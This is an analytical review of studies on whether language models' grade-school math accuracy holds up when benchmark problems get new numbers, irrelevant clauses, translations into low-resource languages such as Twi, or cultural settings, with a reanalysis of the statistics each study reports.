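A better test would compare each new problem with the original it came from. In May 2026, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analysed the answers in this way. They used a mixed model, a regression that estimates one effect across all questions while letting the questions differ in difficulty:

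$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V_{ij} + u_i.$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the language model solves version $j$ of question $i$, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds. $V_{ij}$ is 0 for the original and 1 for a new version. The baseline for each question is $u_i$, which is positive for easy questions and negative for hard ones. The coefficient of interest is $\beta_1$, the change in the log-odds when the names and numbers are new.

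Without $u_i$, the analysis would treat 50 versions of one problem as 50 unrelated pieces of evidence. To measure the uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues refitted the regression 2,000 times, each time on a random draw of whole templates.

The result is easier to read as an odds ratio, $e^{\beta_1}$, where 1 means no effect. For phi-2, the model with the largest drop, the ratio was 0.23. If phi-2 has an 80% chance of solving a particular original problem, its odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying by 0.23 gives 0.92 to 1, or a 48% chance of solving a new version of it.

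Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new problems, and none did significantly better. With 20 tests at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance alone. After a correction for multiple tests, only phi-2's drop was still significant.

The other 12 models may also have had a real drop. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the new problems, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The test also has limited power, because each model answers only 100 original problems, however many new ones it solves. Even the 7.1-point drop for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B was not statistically significant. However, the 20 results aren't independent, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those were slightly easier than the new problems, nearly every model would do worse on the new ones.

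Some results in the rerun also differ greatly from the 2024 figures, which Długosz and colleagues attribute mainly to updated model files. A copying error seems more likely for the largest differences, because five base models in the 2024 results have exactly the same scores on the new problems as their instruction-tuned versions, down to the second decimal of the standard deviation. One of them, Gemma 7B, fell from 50% to 25.6% in the 2024 results but only from 48% to 47.7% in the rerun. Another, Llama 3 8B, rose from 61% to 74.6% in the 2024 results but fell from 55% to 47.4% in the rerun. Two of the four significant differences that Ivanova and colleagues found were for these two models.

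### Larger numbers

If the original questions were easier, it was most likely because their numbers were smaller. Ivanova and colleagues noticed this difference in the template about the toys. The template can't reproduce the original question because its total is always at least 100 and its answer at least 85, while the original has a total of 62 and an answer of 14.

Długosz and colleagues confirmed the shift across the whole benchmark. They also gave each problem a score for the size of its numbers, the sum of their base-10 logarithms:

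$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n.$$

Each extra digit adds about 1. Sophie's problem has a score of 5.1 and Valeria's 7.4. Adding this score to the regression shows how much of the effect remains when number size is held constant. These are the eight models with a significant drop:

| Model | Originals | New problems | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, adjusted for number size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
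| phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2B | 19% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 69% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mathstral 7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 55% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 31% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 (not significant) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 (not significant) |

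The adjustment removes significance in four of the eight cases but doesn't remove the effect. On the log-odds scale, number size accounts for about half of Phi-3.5-mini's drop, two-fifths of Mistral's and only about a fifth for the two Gemma models. The Gemma results were close to the significance threshold, so a small change was enough to make them non-significant. The score is also crude, since it ignores fractions, decimals and whether a sum involves carrying.

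Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered arithmetic errors and thought them unimportant. They checked the equations that Gemma 2 9B wrote in its answers and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new problems. But if a problem takes four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, those rates would give accuracies of 95.7% and 93.4%, a difference that accounts for about 2 of the 7.9 points the model lost. Their argument is much stronger for the version with two added clauses, where 97.1% of equations were correct. At that rate, even problems with six calculations would give 84% accuracy, but the model scored 41.8%.

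Whether an arithmetic mistake counts as a reasoning error depends partly on how reasoning is defined. Ivanova and colleagues divide solving a word problem into two steps, translating the text into operations and carrying them out, and regard only the first as reasoning. Długosz and colleagues agree. The distinction matters less to a user who needs the right answer, but it matters for the claim in the 2024 paper, which was about reasoning.

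### Different models, different failures

Długosz and colleagues then changed the worked examples in the prompt to see what would eliminate the drop. One version only reworded the solutions. Another listed the given quantities and the target before each solution. Two more asked for a short Python program, which an interpreter ran, so the model no longer did the arithmetic.

- phi-2 still did significantly worse on the new problems with both kinds of written solution, but not when it wrote code. This points to weak arithmetic.
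- Gemma 2B's drop survived the rewording and vanished when the solution began with a list of quantities. The model may lose track of which value belongs to which object, and the list keeps them in view.
- Llama 3 8B often returned nothing at all in the new written formats, and its accuracy on the originals fell from 55% to 21% and 16%. Following the format and solving the problem seem to have been too much at once.
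- Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral showed a drop only with the standard prompt, and number size did not explain it. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for these two except patterns learned from the training data.

These are hypotheses, and some have little evidence behind them. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared with the list partly because its score on the originals fell from 21% with the reworded solutions to 12%, while its score on the new problems rose from 10.9% to 14.5%. With 100 originals, the fall amounts to nine questions. The last two models might also have memorized nothing and instead be sensitive to the format of the prompt.

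A single answer can contain more than one kind of failure. On Valeria's problem, Mistral 7B Instruct added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total from the sum, got −80, and wrote that the problem contained an error. A calculator would have corrected the addition but not the order of the subtraction.

The critique tested only models with 27 billion parameters or fewer, none of them recent and none a reasoning model. Its results undercut the claim that new names and numbers alone reveal a general lack of reasoning, but Długosz and colleagues did not test the added or irrelevant clauses, which caused the largest drops in accuracy in 2024.

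### Retests on newer models

Newer models lose very little when only the names and numbers change. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (May 2026), Kutakh tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 of the new problems and their originals. The model attempted each problem in three ways: by reasoning in words, by writing one program, and by writing code in steps and seeing the result of each step before continuing.

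| Method | Originals | New problems | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
| Code in steps | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

Writing code did not help. Kutakh suggests that Haiku 4.5 already handles grade-school arithmetic reliably, so an interpreter has few errors to correct and will still run a program that sets up the problem wrongly. In earlier research that Kutakh cites, using much larger numbers cut accuracy by about 70% for models that reasoned in words and 14% for models that wrote code.

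The differences between the methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.096), and one template had a large influence on them. In this problem, Allan buys 60 cannolis "and 40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". The wording is ambiguous, because "the number of cannolis" could mean the 60 he bought or the 100 he now has. Both code methods failed on 9 of the 11 new versions, and reasoning in words failed on 2.

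Some of the remaining answers marked wrong may be correct. In another problem, a flower bed is 111 feet long, each plant is 12 inches wide, and Pat leaves 1.5 feet between plants. She owns 17 and pays $6 for each of the others. A plant and a gap take up 2.5 feet, so the bed holds about 44 plants and Pat must buy 27, which costs $162. All three methods kept giving about this answer, but Kutakh attributes it to a basic misunderstanding by the model. The official answer of $342 comes from ignoring the width of the plants, and templates copy such flaws into every new version of a problem.

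Haiku 4.5's small drop doesn't rule out memorization either. GSM-Symbolic was public before the model's training cutoff, so the model may have seen the new problems too. Generating fresh problems from the templates, or writing new ones from scratch as in GSM1k, would solve this.

The irrelevant clauses are harder to retest because Mirzadeh and colleagues never released the version of the problems that contains them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a reconstruction in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distracting clause for each of 1,000 problems. Of these, 945 were usable, and GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant. One approved clause offered a discount on purchases of 50 or more, in a problem where the customer buys fewer. A rejected clause said that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which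 could well change the total.

With all the clauses included, GPT-4o, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 showed drops similar to those of 2024. With only the approved clauses, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* presents this as a sign that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models. But GPT-4o was in the original study, and the retest used a version from August 2024. If its drop also disappears, the difference lies in the clauses, not in later progress, and some of the original result may also have come from ambiguous questions.

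How much is uncertain, because the filter may have removed the difficulty along with the ambiguity. The filter used a language model to judge which clauses a reasonable solver might act on, and that model may be misled by the same clauses as the models under test. Filtering with a second model kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, so it is far from clear which clauses are ambiguous, though the drops were again indistinguishable from zero. With 117 questions, the test could also miss a real loss of a few points.

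Ambiguity doesn't excuse every failure from 2024. For example, o1-mini was wrong to subtract five kiwis for being small, since small kiwis still count towards the total. Golsefid's tests offer some independent support for the newer models, since irrelevant sentences barely affected o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Evidence is still missing on how people answer the questions with disputed clauses. The question is at fault if most people also subtract the reviewed baskets, and the model is at fault if most people ignore the clause.

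## Translating the question

Translating a problem changes all of its wording but keeps its numbers and answer the same. Strong models score less than 10 points lower on grade-school problems translated into Chinese or French than on the English originals. Some of these models lose about 50 points when the problems are translated into Twi, a Ghanaian language with little text available for training.

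That fall is the translation drop. A separate matter is how much more accuracy a model loses when someone then varies the translated question, for example by changing its digits. The same variation lowers accuracy in English too, so only the excess over English counts. Let $A$ be accuracy on the originals and $A'$ accuracy on the variants, in English ($en$) or another language ($\ell$). Then

$$\underbrace{A'_{en} - A'_{\ell}}_{\text{gap on variants}} = \underbrace{(A_{en} - A_{\ell})}_{\text{translation drop}} + \underbrace{(A_{\ell} - A'_{\ell}) - (A_{en} - A'_{en})}_{\text{extra loss}}.$$

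Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *MGSM-Pro*, measured the effects of both translation and new digits. On the original problems, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 98.0% in English and 77.8% in Twi, a gap of 20.2 points. With new digits, its accuracy fell 3.6 points to 94.4% in English and 7.2 points to 70.6% in Twi. The extra 3.6-point loss in Twi widened the gap to 23.8 points.

### Accuracy in 36 languages

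The usual test of translated mathematics is MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems in ten languages besides English. Strong models now solve nearly all of these in English. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolyMath*, therefore built a harder benchmark in 18 languages, with 125 problems at each of four levels. The easiest level comes from MGSM, and the hardest consists of Olympiad problems and some frontier mathematics. The overall score gives harder levels more weight:

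$$\text{score} = \frac{a_1 + 2a_2 + 4a_3 + 8a_4}{15},$$

where $a_1$ is accuracy on the easiest level and $a_4$ on the hardest.

In 2025 the top two models were Qwen3-235B in thinking mode, which scored 54.6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 52.2. Both solved about 40% of the hardest problems, and scores differed by up to 10 points between languages. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the language gap is for the best current models.

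PolyMath's questions were all originally in English, although *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?* (2026) describes them as reflecting the culture of each language region. Translation changes the harder questions less because they contain more formulas. Ordinary language makes up 97% of the text at the easiest level but only 44% to 56% at the others.

*PLURAMATH* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) added 18 more languages, from Hindi and Polish to Upper Sorbian, which has about 13,000 native speakers. Native speakers with training in mathematics or computer science checked the machine translations. Across 27 models, the average score was 2.15 points lower in the new languages than in English, German, Russian and Spanish. The gap was smallest for Greek and Polish (0.67 points) and largest for Chuvash and Amharic (4.86). Languages with more text and language technology tended to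 rank higher (rank correlation 0.646, p = 0.0038).

The ranking is plausible, but the size of the gap means very little, because most models could not finish the harder problems. Hämmerl and colleagues set a limit of 2,000 tokens on each answer, including the reasoning trace. Some of the average lengths they report are above 2,000, so the limit may not have worked in the same way for every model, but its effects are easy to see:

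- In English, Qwen3-235B solved 92.8% of the easiest problems, 3.2% at the next level and none above that. Its score was 6.6, far below the 54.6 that Wang and colleagues reported.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a final answer in the required form to only about 26% of the problems, roughly the share that belongs to the easiest level.
- The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 25.2 in English at low reasoning effort and 15.6 at high effort. More reasoning should not make a model worse at Olympiad problems, but it does use up the tokens sooner.

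Hämmerl and colleagues suggest that their scores are lower than the published ones because they ran each problem only once. That can't be the main reason, because extra runs don't raise the expected score.

The weighting then shrinks the gap, because the easiest level counts for only a fifteenth of the score. A model that solves only the easiest problems can't score above 6.7, and if its accuracy on them fell by 30 points in another language, its overall score would fall by only 2. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) leaves out PolyMath's hardest level for a similar reason. The models it covers solved so few of those problems in any language that comparing languages would have been meaningless.

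In principle, the token limit could also create a gap where none exists, because the same content takes many more tokens in some languages. With the tokenizer of a small Qwen model, the easiest problems average 60 tokens in English, 141 in Chuvash, 228 in Greek and 471 in Odia. If solutions lengthen in the same proportion as the questions, 2,000 tokens of Odia hold about as much as 255 tokens of English. But token counts don't explain how the languages rank by gap size. Greek takes nearly four times as many tokens as English but has one of the smallest gaps, while Chuvash takes far fewer than Greek and has one of the largest.

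Even the easiest level has odd results. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 83.2% in English and between 53.6% and 60.0% in German, Russian and Spanish, yet it averaged about 69% in the 18 less-resourced languages. A model that solved nearly 98% of Kutakh's original GSM8K problems is unlikely to fail 40% of similar ones in German. The scoring is a more likely cause. It required an exact match with the answer key, so "18 dollars" might count as wrong where the key has "18". There is a similar discrepancy for gpt-oss-120b, which scored 77.6% here in English but 96.4% in the tests by Xu and colleagues, although both sets of questions come from MGSM.

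### New digits in nine languages

MGSM-Pro avoids some of these problems by staying with grade-school arithmetic and allowing 4,096 tokens. It covers four high-resource languages (English, Chinese, French and Japanese) and five low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi). Xu and colleagues turned 248 MGSM problems into templates and filled each with five sets of new values.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, earning $18. The template changes the 16 and the 2 but leaves "three" and "four" alone, because it varies only numbers written as digits. Another version adds an irrelevant sentence, such as "Janet's uncle brings 41 apples to her every week." The apples clearly don't affect the egg money, so this sentence is a fairer test than the disputed clauses in the reconstruction of GSM-NoOp.

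Xu and colleagues told the models to explain their steps in English whatever the language of the question. They switched off thinking mode where they could and used the lowest setting for models that didn't allow this, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, so the results may understate what these models can do with more thinking.

The table shows accuracy in English and Twi, in percent, with the two quantities defined above in points.

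| Model | English, original | English, new digits | Twi, original | Twi, new digits | Translation drop | Extra loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98.0 | 94.4 | 77.8 | 70.6 | 20.2 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8 | 83.1 | 65.3 | 51.5 | 31.5 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0 | 91.5 | 52.8 | 43.2 | 45.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 | 96.8 | 92.8 | 46.8 | 38.5 | 50.0 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.4 | 92.7 | 48.0 | 38.0 | 50.4 | 4.3 |
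| gpt-oss-120b | 96.4 | 93.5 | 44.8 | 39.0 | 51.6 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4 | 81.5 | 41.9 | 31.5 | 54.5 | −4.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6 | 81.6 | 18.1 | 13.4 | 77.5 | −9.3 |

For every model in the table, translation affects accuracy far more than changing the digits does. The extra loss from changing the digits is at most 4.3 points, and for two models it is negative. But low starting accuracy limits how many points a model can lose. Gemma 3 27B solved 18.1% of the Twi originals, so it could lose at most 18.1 points there, fewer than it could in English.

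Proportions give a fairer comparison. Suppose solving a problem takes two separate steps, understanding the text and calculating the answer, and new digits affect only the calculation. New digits should then remove the same share of correct answers in every language. With new digits, Gemini 3.0 Pro kept 96.3% of its English accuracy. Keeping the same share in Twi would have left it with 74.9%, but it scored 70.6%. All eight models lost a larger share of their correct answers in Twi than in English.

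Odds give the opposite result. Gemini 3.0 Pro's error rate nearly tripled in English, from 2.0% to 5.6%, but rose by only a third in Twi, from 22.2% to 29.4%. The odds ratios, which Długosz and colleagues used, are 0.34 for English and 0.69 for Twi, where lower means a larger loss. Whether models are less robust in Twi therefore depends on the scale. The proportional measure seems the most sensible here because it follows from how a word problem is solved, but a claim that depends on the choice of scale is not strong.

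The results also don't divide consistently between high-resource and low-resource languages. Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 93.0% in Swahili, almost the same as in English. When questions had both new digits and an irrelevant sentence, the median drop for the five commercial models was 4.7 points in Chinese, 7.5 in Swahili, 8.8 in English and 13.5 in Twi. The larger drop in English than in Swahili is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' view that high-resource languages are more robust. Igbo, Yoruba and Twi fit that view most clearly.

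Part of the drop in every language may be due to harder arithmetic, since Xu and colleagues do not mention matching the size of the new numbers to the old ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash made arithmetic errors on 14.8% of the new English problems, and its total drop in English was 13.7 points. Harder arithmetic would explain less of the extra loss in Twi, because larger numbers should make the calculation harder in both languages.

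Memory could explain why new digits lower accuracy more in Twi. A model that only partly understands a Twi question may still recognise the ducks, the 16 eggs and the $2, and recall the published solution. New digits make the recalled solution useless, so the model has to rely on its reading of the text. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and faulty templates, discussed below, could have the same effect.

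Adding an irrelevant sentence also lowers accuracy more in languages where the models are weaker. Adding one along with new names, which made little difference by themselves, lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by 4.1 points in English and 11.1 in Twi. Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by 1.8 points in English and 2.9 in Twi.

A model's rank in high-resource languages is a poor guide to its rank in low-resource ones. When names, digits and the irrelevant sentence all changed, gpt-oss-120b came third of 18 models in the high-resource group and ninth in the low-resource group. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from twelfth to third. It is relatively weak at arithmetic without a thinking mode but handles the African languages better than most of the other models.

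### Understanding the question or reasoning in the language

A model can fail a translated problem because it misreads the question or because it reasons less well in that language. Most of the evidence points to misreading, at least for short problems. In the results above, the Twi scores fell even though only the question was in Twi and the models were told to reason in English throughout.

Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify the errors on problems with new digits. The table gives the percentage of all problems with each kind of error, and one answer can have several kinds.

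| | DeepSeek V3, misunderstood language | DeepSeek V3, arithmetic | Gemini 2.5 Flash, misunderstood language | Gemini 2.5 Flash, arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Swahili | 7.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 10.0 |
| Igbo | 26.0 | 3.6 | 22.0 | 10.0 |
| Yoruba | 39.6 | 6.0 | 18.4 | 11.2 |
| Twi | 62.0 | 3.2 | 39.2 | 10.8 |

DeepSeek V3 answered 38.0% of these Twi problems correctly, and practically every wrong answer involved a misunderstanding of the language. Arithmetic errors were no more common than in English. Logical errors rose from 5.2% to 52.4%, but Xu and colleagues observed that misreadings often led to them. A model that takes "twice as many" to mean "two more" will set up the wrong calculation even if its logic is sound.

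The exact percentages may be inaccurate. Human annotators agreed with at least 90% of GPT-5.4's classifications in Chinese and Yoruba, but they were reviewing existing classifications, which tends to produce more agreement than classifying the errors from scratch. Nobody checked the classifications in Twi, the language in which GPT-5.4 itself is most likely to misread a question.

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of the reasoning trace's language more directly. They repeated the new-digit test with the same questions, but told two models to reason in the language of the question. DeepSeek V3's average accuracy fell from 74.2% to 72.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 72.7% to 71.8%. Neither model's accuracy fell by more than 4 points in any language.

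In Yoruba, translating the question reduced DeepSeek V3's accuracy far more than changing the language of reasoning did. When told to reason in English, the model solved 92.7% of the English problems and 57.1% of the Yoruba ones, a loss of 35.6 points. When told to reason in Yoruba as well, it solved 53.7% of the Yoruba problems, a further loss of 3.4 points. This comparison assumes that the model followed the instruction, which it may not have done.

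The losses from reasoning in Swahili, Amharic, Igbo and Yoruba were statistically significant, while those in English, Chinese and Twi were not. However, the test treated five versions of the same problem as independent, so it probably overstates the significance.

The language of the trace may matter more when the trace is long. The solution to a grade-school problem takes a few sentences, but a competition problem can take thousands of tokens, which leaves much more room for awkward phrasing or a wrong term to cause errors. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models often reasoned in a language other than the question's, and that those that did sometimes performed better. Telling the models to reason in English generally raised their scores on PolyMath, while telling them to use the question's language usually lowered them.

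If models had trouble only with reading the question, translating it back into English should help. Hämmerl and colleagues tried this, and also told models to reason in English about the untranslated question. Neither made much difference for most models. This is weak evidence against the reading explanation, because the translation system they list is small, with 600 million parameters, and will have added errors. The token limit would also have lowered scores in every condition.

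They also found a moderate correlation of 0.45 between the models' mathematical accuracy and how well they translate. That would fit the reading explanation too, but the translation scores look wrong. Even DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only about 10 out of 100 for translating Dutch into English, which is an easy pair for a model of that size.

### Errors in the translations

A model may also be marked wrong because the translator dropped a condition or changed a number.

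French MGSM probably contains faults of this kind. The ten models in Xu and colleagues' main results scored between 89.1% and 98.4% on the English originals, but between 88.7% and 91.5% on the French translations. Gemini 3.0 Pro did much better in Swahili (97.6%) than in French (90.7%), even though far more French text is available for training. Such different models probably all stop at about 91% because roughly one French question in twelve is faulty, or because the software misreads some French answers.

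Translation errors can't account for most of the drop in Twi. Gemini 3.0 Pro solved 70.6% of the Twi problems with new digits, where a memorized answer would not have helped. Unless it was often right by luck, at least 70% of those questions must be solvable as written. GPT-5 solved only 38.5%, 54 points below its English score. Even if the other 29% or so were all faulty and GPT-5 failed every one, it must also have failed solvable questions that make up at least 32% of the set.

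The risk is greater when nobody corrects the translations. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o draft the translations and language experts correct them. On the three harder levels, the experts found errors that affected the meaning in 15% to 20% of the Swahili drafts but in no more than 1.6% of the French ones. Suppose a model would solve 90% of the problems in either language if they were translated correctly, but always fails the faulty ones. If 20% of the Swahili questions were faulty, its accuracy would fall to 72%. The uncorrected benchmark would show an 18-point language gap caused entirely by translation errors, and the gap would be widest in the languages where one would expect models to be weak.

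Some errors survived the correction or came from older data. While preparing their own translations, Hämmerl and colleagues found several in PolyMath:

- A German problem has someone working "35 weeks per week" instead of 35 hours.
- A Russian problem leaves out the word "annual". Sylvie earns $600 a month and gets three yearly raises of $60, so she ends up with $780 a month, or $9,360 a year. The answer key has the annual figure, but a model that answers 780 has read the Russian text correctly.
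- The text of one supposedly Spanish problem is in Vietnamese.

The German and Russian problems belong to the easiest level, so the errors probably come from MGSM itself.

Hämmerl and colleagues also list three English problems whose answers in the key they consider wrong, but only one of their corrections is clearly right. It concerns the area within a certain distance of a cube's corner. Another correction is wrong. In that problem, a neighborhood has 60 dogs, two cats for every dog, and 12 fewer rabbits than dogs and cats combined, which makes 60 + 120 + 168 = 348 pets, as in the original key, not 195 as they propose. The third depends on how "a^abc" is read. The minimum is 729 if the exponent is only the first letter after the caret and 3^28 if it is the whole product. A wrong answer in the key lowers scores in all languages, so it doesn't create a gap between them.

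Human checking also varied widely. PluraMath's annotators changed all 500 drafts in Uzbek and Kazakh but fewer than 10 in Odia. The Odia drafts may have been better, since they came from a system built for Indian languages, but a single person checked them and may have been more lenient. Odia was also among the hardest languages for the models, and uncorrected translation errors could be part of the reason.

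The templates in MGSM-Pro carry a different risk, which affects the extra loss but not the translation drop. Gemini 2.0 Flash marked which digits in each translated problem correspond to which digits in the English one. Native speakers corrected 4% to 9% of these templates in Chinese, French and Japanese, and 67% to 72% in the five African languages. An automatic check then confirmed that each label appeared as often as in the English template, but a template with the labels for the 16 eggs and the $2 swapped would still pass. In Twi, for example, the original question would be fine, but every version with new digits would have those two numbers swapped, and models would seem less robust. The native speakers probably caught most such mistakes, but an extra loss of 3 or 4 points is small enough that a few missed ones would matter.

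## Changing the cultural setting

Translating a GSM8K problem leaves its American setting in place, so Janet still sells her duck eggs for dollars at a farmers' market. Cultural perturbations change the setting and usually keep the question in English. Accuracy then tends to fall by a few percentage points, though unfamiliar culture may cause only part of the drop.

Researchers use the word "cultural" for three different changes:

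- Swapped details leave the sum alone. In GSM8K, Lisa sells three and a half boxes of chocolate bars and Peter sells four and a half, 64 bars in all, so a box holds 8. In a Pakistani version, Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah sell sai bhaji, a spinach dish, and the answer is still 8.
- Customs can determine which sum to do. In France, someone can buy a house *en viager*, paying a lump sum and then a monthly amount until the occupant dies. One question has a lump sum of €90,000, payments of €500 a month and a house worth €150,000 that gains 1% a year. It asks at what age of the occupant, who is 72, the purchase becomes a bad deal. After $n$ years the buyer has paid 90,000 + 6,000$n$ for a house worth 150,000 × 1.01$^n$. The cost overtakes the value after 14 years, when the occupant is 86.
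- Local facts can supply a missing number. The viager question doesn't actually give the occupant's age. It says that she was born in the year of the sixth Cannes Film Festival, which was 1953.

Swapping details is the only way of changing the cultural setting that clearly keeps the correct answer the same. A model that fails the viager question may reason well but not know how a viager sale works.

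### GSM8K in six countries

Karim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Cultural Translation*, adapted 1,198 GSM8K test problems to Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname. They chose Pakistan because they know it well and the others mainly for their low levels of development. The adaptation had three steps:

1. GPT-4o marked the names, foods, currencies and other cultural details in each problem. Two people checked 130 problems and found the marking faultless in 73.8% and 79.2% of them, so the team went through several rounds of correction.
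2. For each country, the team compiled lists of local replacements from websites and Wikipedia.
3. A script inserted the replacements and left the numbers as they were.

Fourteen models, none of them a reasoning model, then answered every question three times. A question counted as correct only if all three answers were right. Accuracy was lower than on the originals in all 84 combinations of model and country, by 2.2 points on average. The table gives the largest drop for seven of the models, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

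| Model | Originals | Variant with the largest drop | Drop (points) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% (94–96) | Pakistan, 94% (92–95) | 1.1 | 28 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 93% (92–95) | Pakistan, 91% (90–93) | 2.0 | 45 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94% (92–95) | Pakistan, 91% (89–92) | 2.9 | 46 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92% (91–94) | Solomon Islands, 89% (88–91) | 3.0 | 62 | 26 |
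| Mistral Large | 92% (91–94) | Somalia, 88% (86–89) | 4.6 | 75 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% (61–67) | Somalia, 58% (55–61) | 5.9 | 185 | 114 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 77% (75–79) | Solomon Islands, 71% (68–73) | 6.3 | 161 | 86 |

Many of the intervals overlap or touch, but they ignore the fact that each variant has its own original. McNemar's test uses these pairs. If $b$ questions went from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, it checks whether the split is more lopsided than coin tosses would produce:

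$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

For Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Pakistani version, this gives 34²/57, or 20.3, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. By this test, 51 of the 84 drops are significant, but they are not fully independent because each model's six comparisons use the same results on the originals.

Requiring three correct answers also makes the drops larger. If errors are independent, a drop from 98% to 97% on a single run becomes a drop of nearly 3 points.

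Karim and colleagues suggest that familiarity with a culture helps a model. Their example is Mistral Saba, which was trained on text from the Middle East and South Asia and answered only three fewer questions correctly on the Pakistani version than on the original. But it answered only four fewer correctly on the Haitian version, so it may just be stable regardless of how familiar the culture is.

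### Five regional versions

In *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free*, Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) made versions of all 1,319 GSM8K test problems for Africa, India, China, Japan and Korea. Gemini 1.5 Flash turned the problems into templates, and GPT-4o mini chose the replacements. Three graduate students from India checked the results. The African version draws on Kenya, Tanzania, Morocco and Nigeria.

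Tomar and colleagues tested six open models with five prompts each. They measured the gap as the ordinary accuracy drop, separately for each region, model and prompt, and used McNemar's test at the 5% level.

Llama 3.1 8B had the largest average gap, 13 points on the African version. Most of that gap comes from one prompt, where accuracy fell from 77.0% to 33.2%. The average gap for the other four prompts was 5 points, and one of them showed no drop.

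Some of the other scores are too low to reflect mathematical ability. Qwen 2.5 72B solved 52% of the originals with the plainest prompt, compared with 94% when asked to think step by step. The software may have failed to find many of the answers. In this model's step-by-step results, which are more believable, the gap ranged from 1.9 points for China to 4.0 for Korea. The study gives no confidence intervals, but if about 100 questions changed between right and wrong, the 4.0-point gap would have a margin of roughly 1.5 points either way.

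Gemma 3 27B appears unaffected by cultural changes only because its results under different prompts cancel out. With the plainest prompt, its accuracy was 93.3% on the original American problems, 1.6 to 4.2 points lower on four regional versions, and 56.9% on the Indian version. With the step-by-step prompt, it scored 86.1% on the originals and 2.8 to 5.4 points higher on the same four versions. It is hard to see why step-by-step thinking would lower accuracy by about 7 points on the American problems alone.

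The abstract says that models with reasoning capabilities cope better with cultural changes. But the study tested no reasoning models, so this claim can only refer to prompts that ask for intermediate steps, and those prompts didn't consistently help.

One published example also raises doubts about the adapted texts. In the original question, Jim watches television for 2 hours and reads for half as long, three times a week, which makes 36 hours in four weeks. Mixtral 8x7B solved this version, but its working left out "three times a week" in all five regional versions. Changing Jim's name is unlikely to have caused the same omission five times. The phrase may have been missing from the template, but readers can't check because the paper prints only the original question.

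### Local names in MGSM-Pro

Some MGSM-Pro variants change only the names of people, places and pets. Native speakers chose the names, so a Swahili problem might have a Zainabu where the older translation had a Carla. New names lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, averaged over nine languages and the 17 models with results, and Xu and colleagues conclude that names barely matter.

In English, however, the typical loss is similar to that in the six-country study. New names lowered accuracy in English by an average of 1.7 points, and 10 of the 17 models lost between 1 and 2 points. Of the four models that appear in both studies, two had similar drops in each. DeepSeek V3 lost 1.8 points with new English names and 1.2 to 3.0 points across the six countries, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 1.9 points with new English names and 1.8 to 2.9 points across the countries. With new English names, Gemma 2 27B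 lost 9.8 points and Gemma 2 9B gained 2.0, whereas both lost between 1.4 and 3.2 points in each of the six countries. The versions and scoring rules also differ, so the comparison is rough.

English names in an English question shouldn't be culturally unfamiliar. Models may therefore lose 1 or 2 points after any change to a published text that they have partly memorized. Neither GSM8K study includes the obvious control of replacing the American names with other American names.

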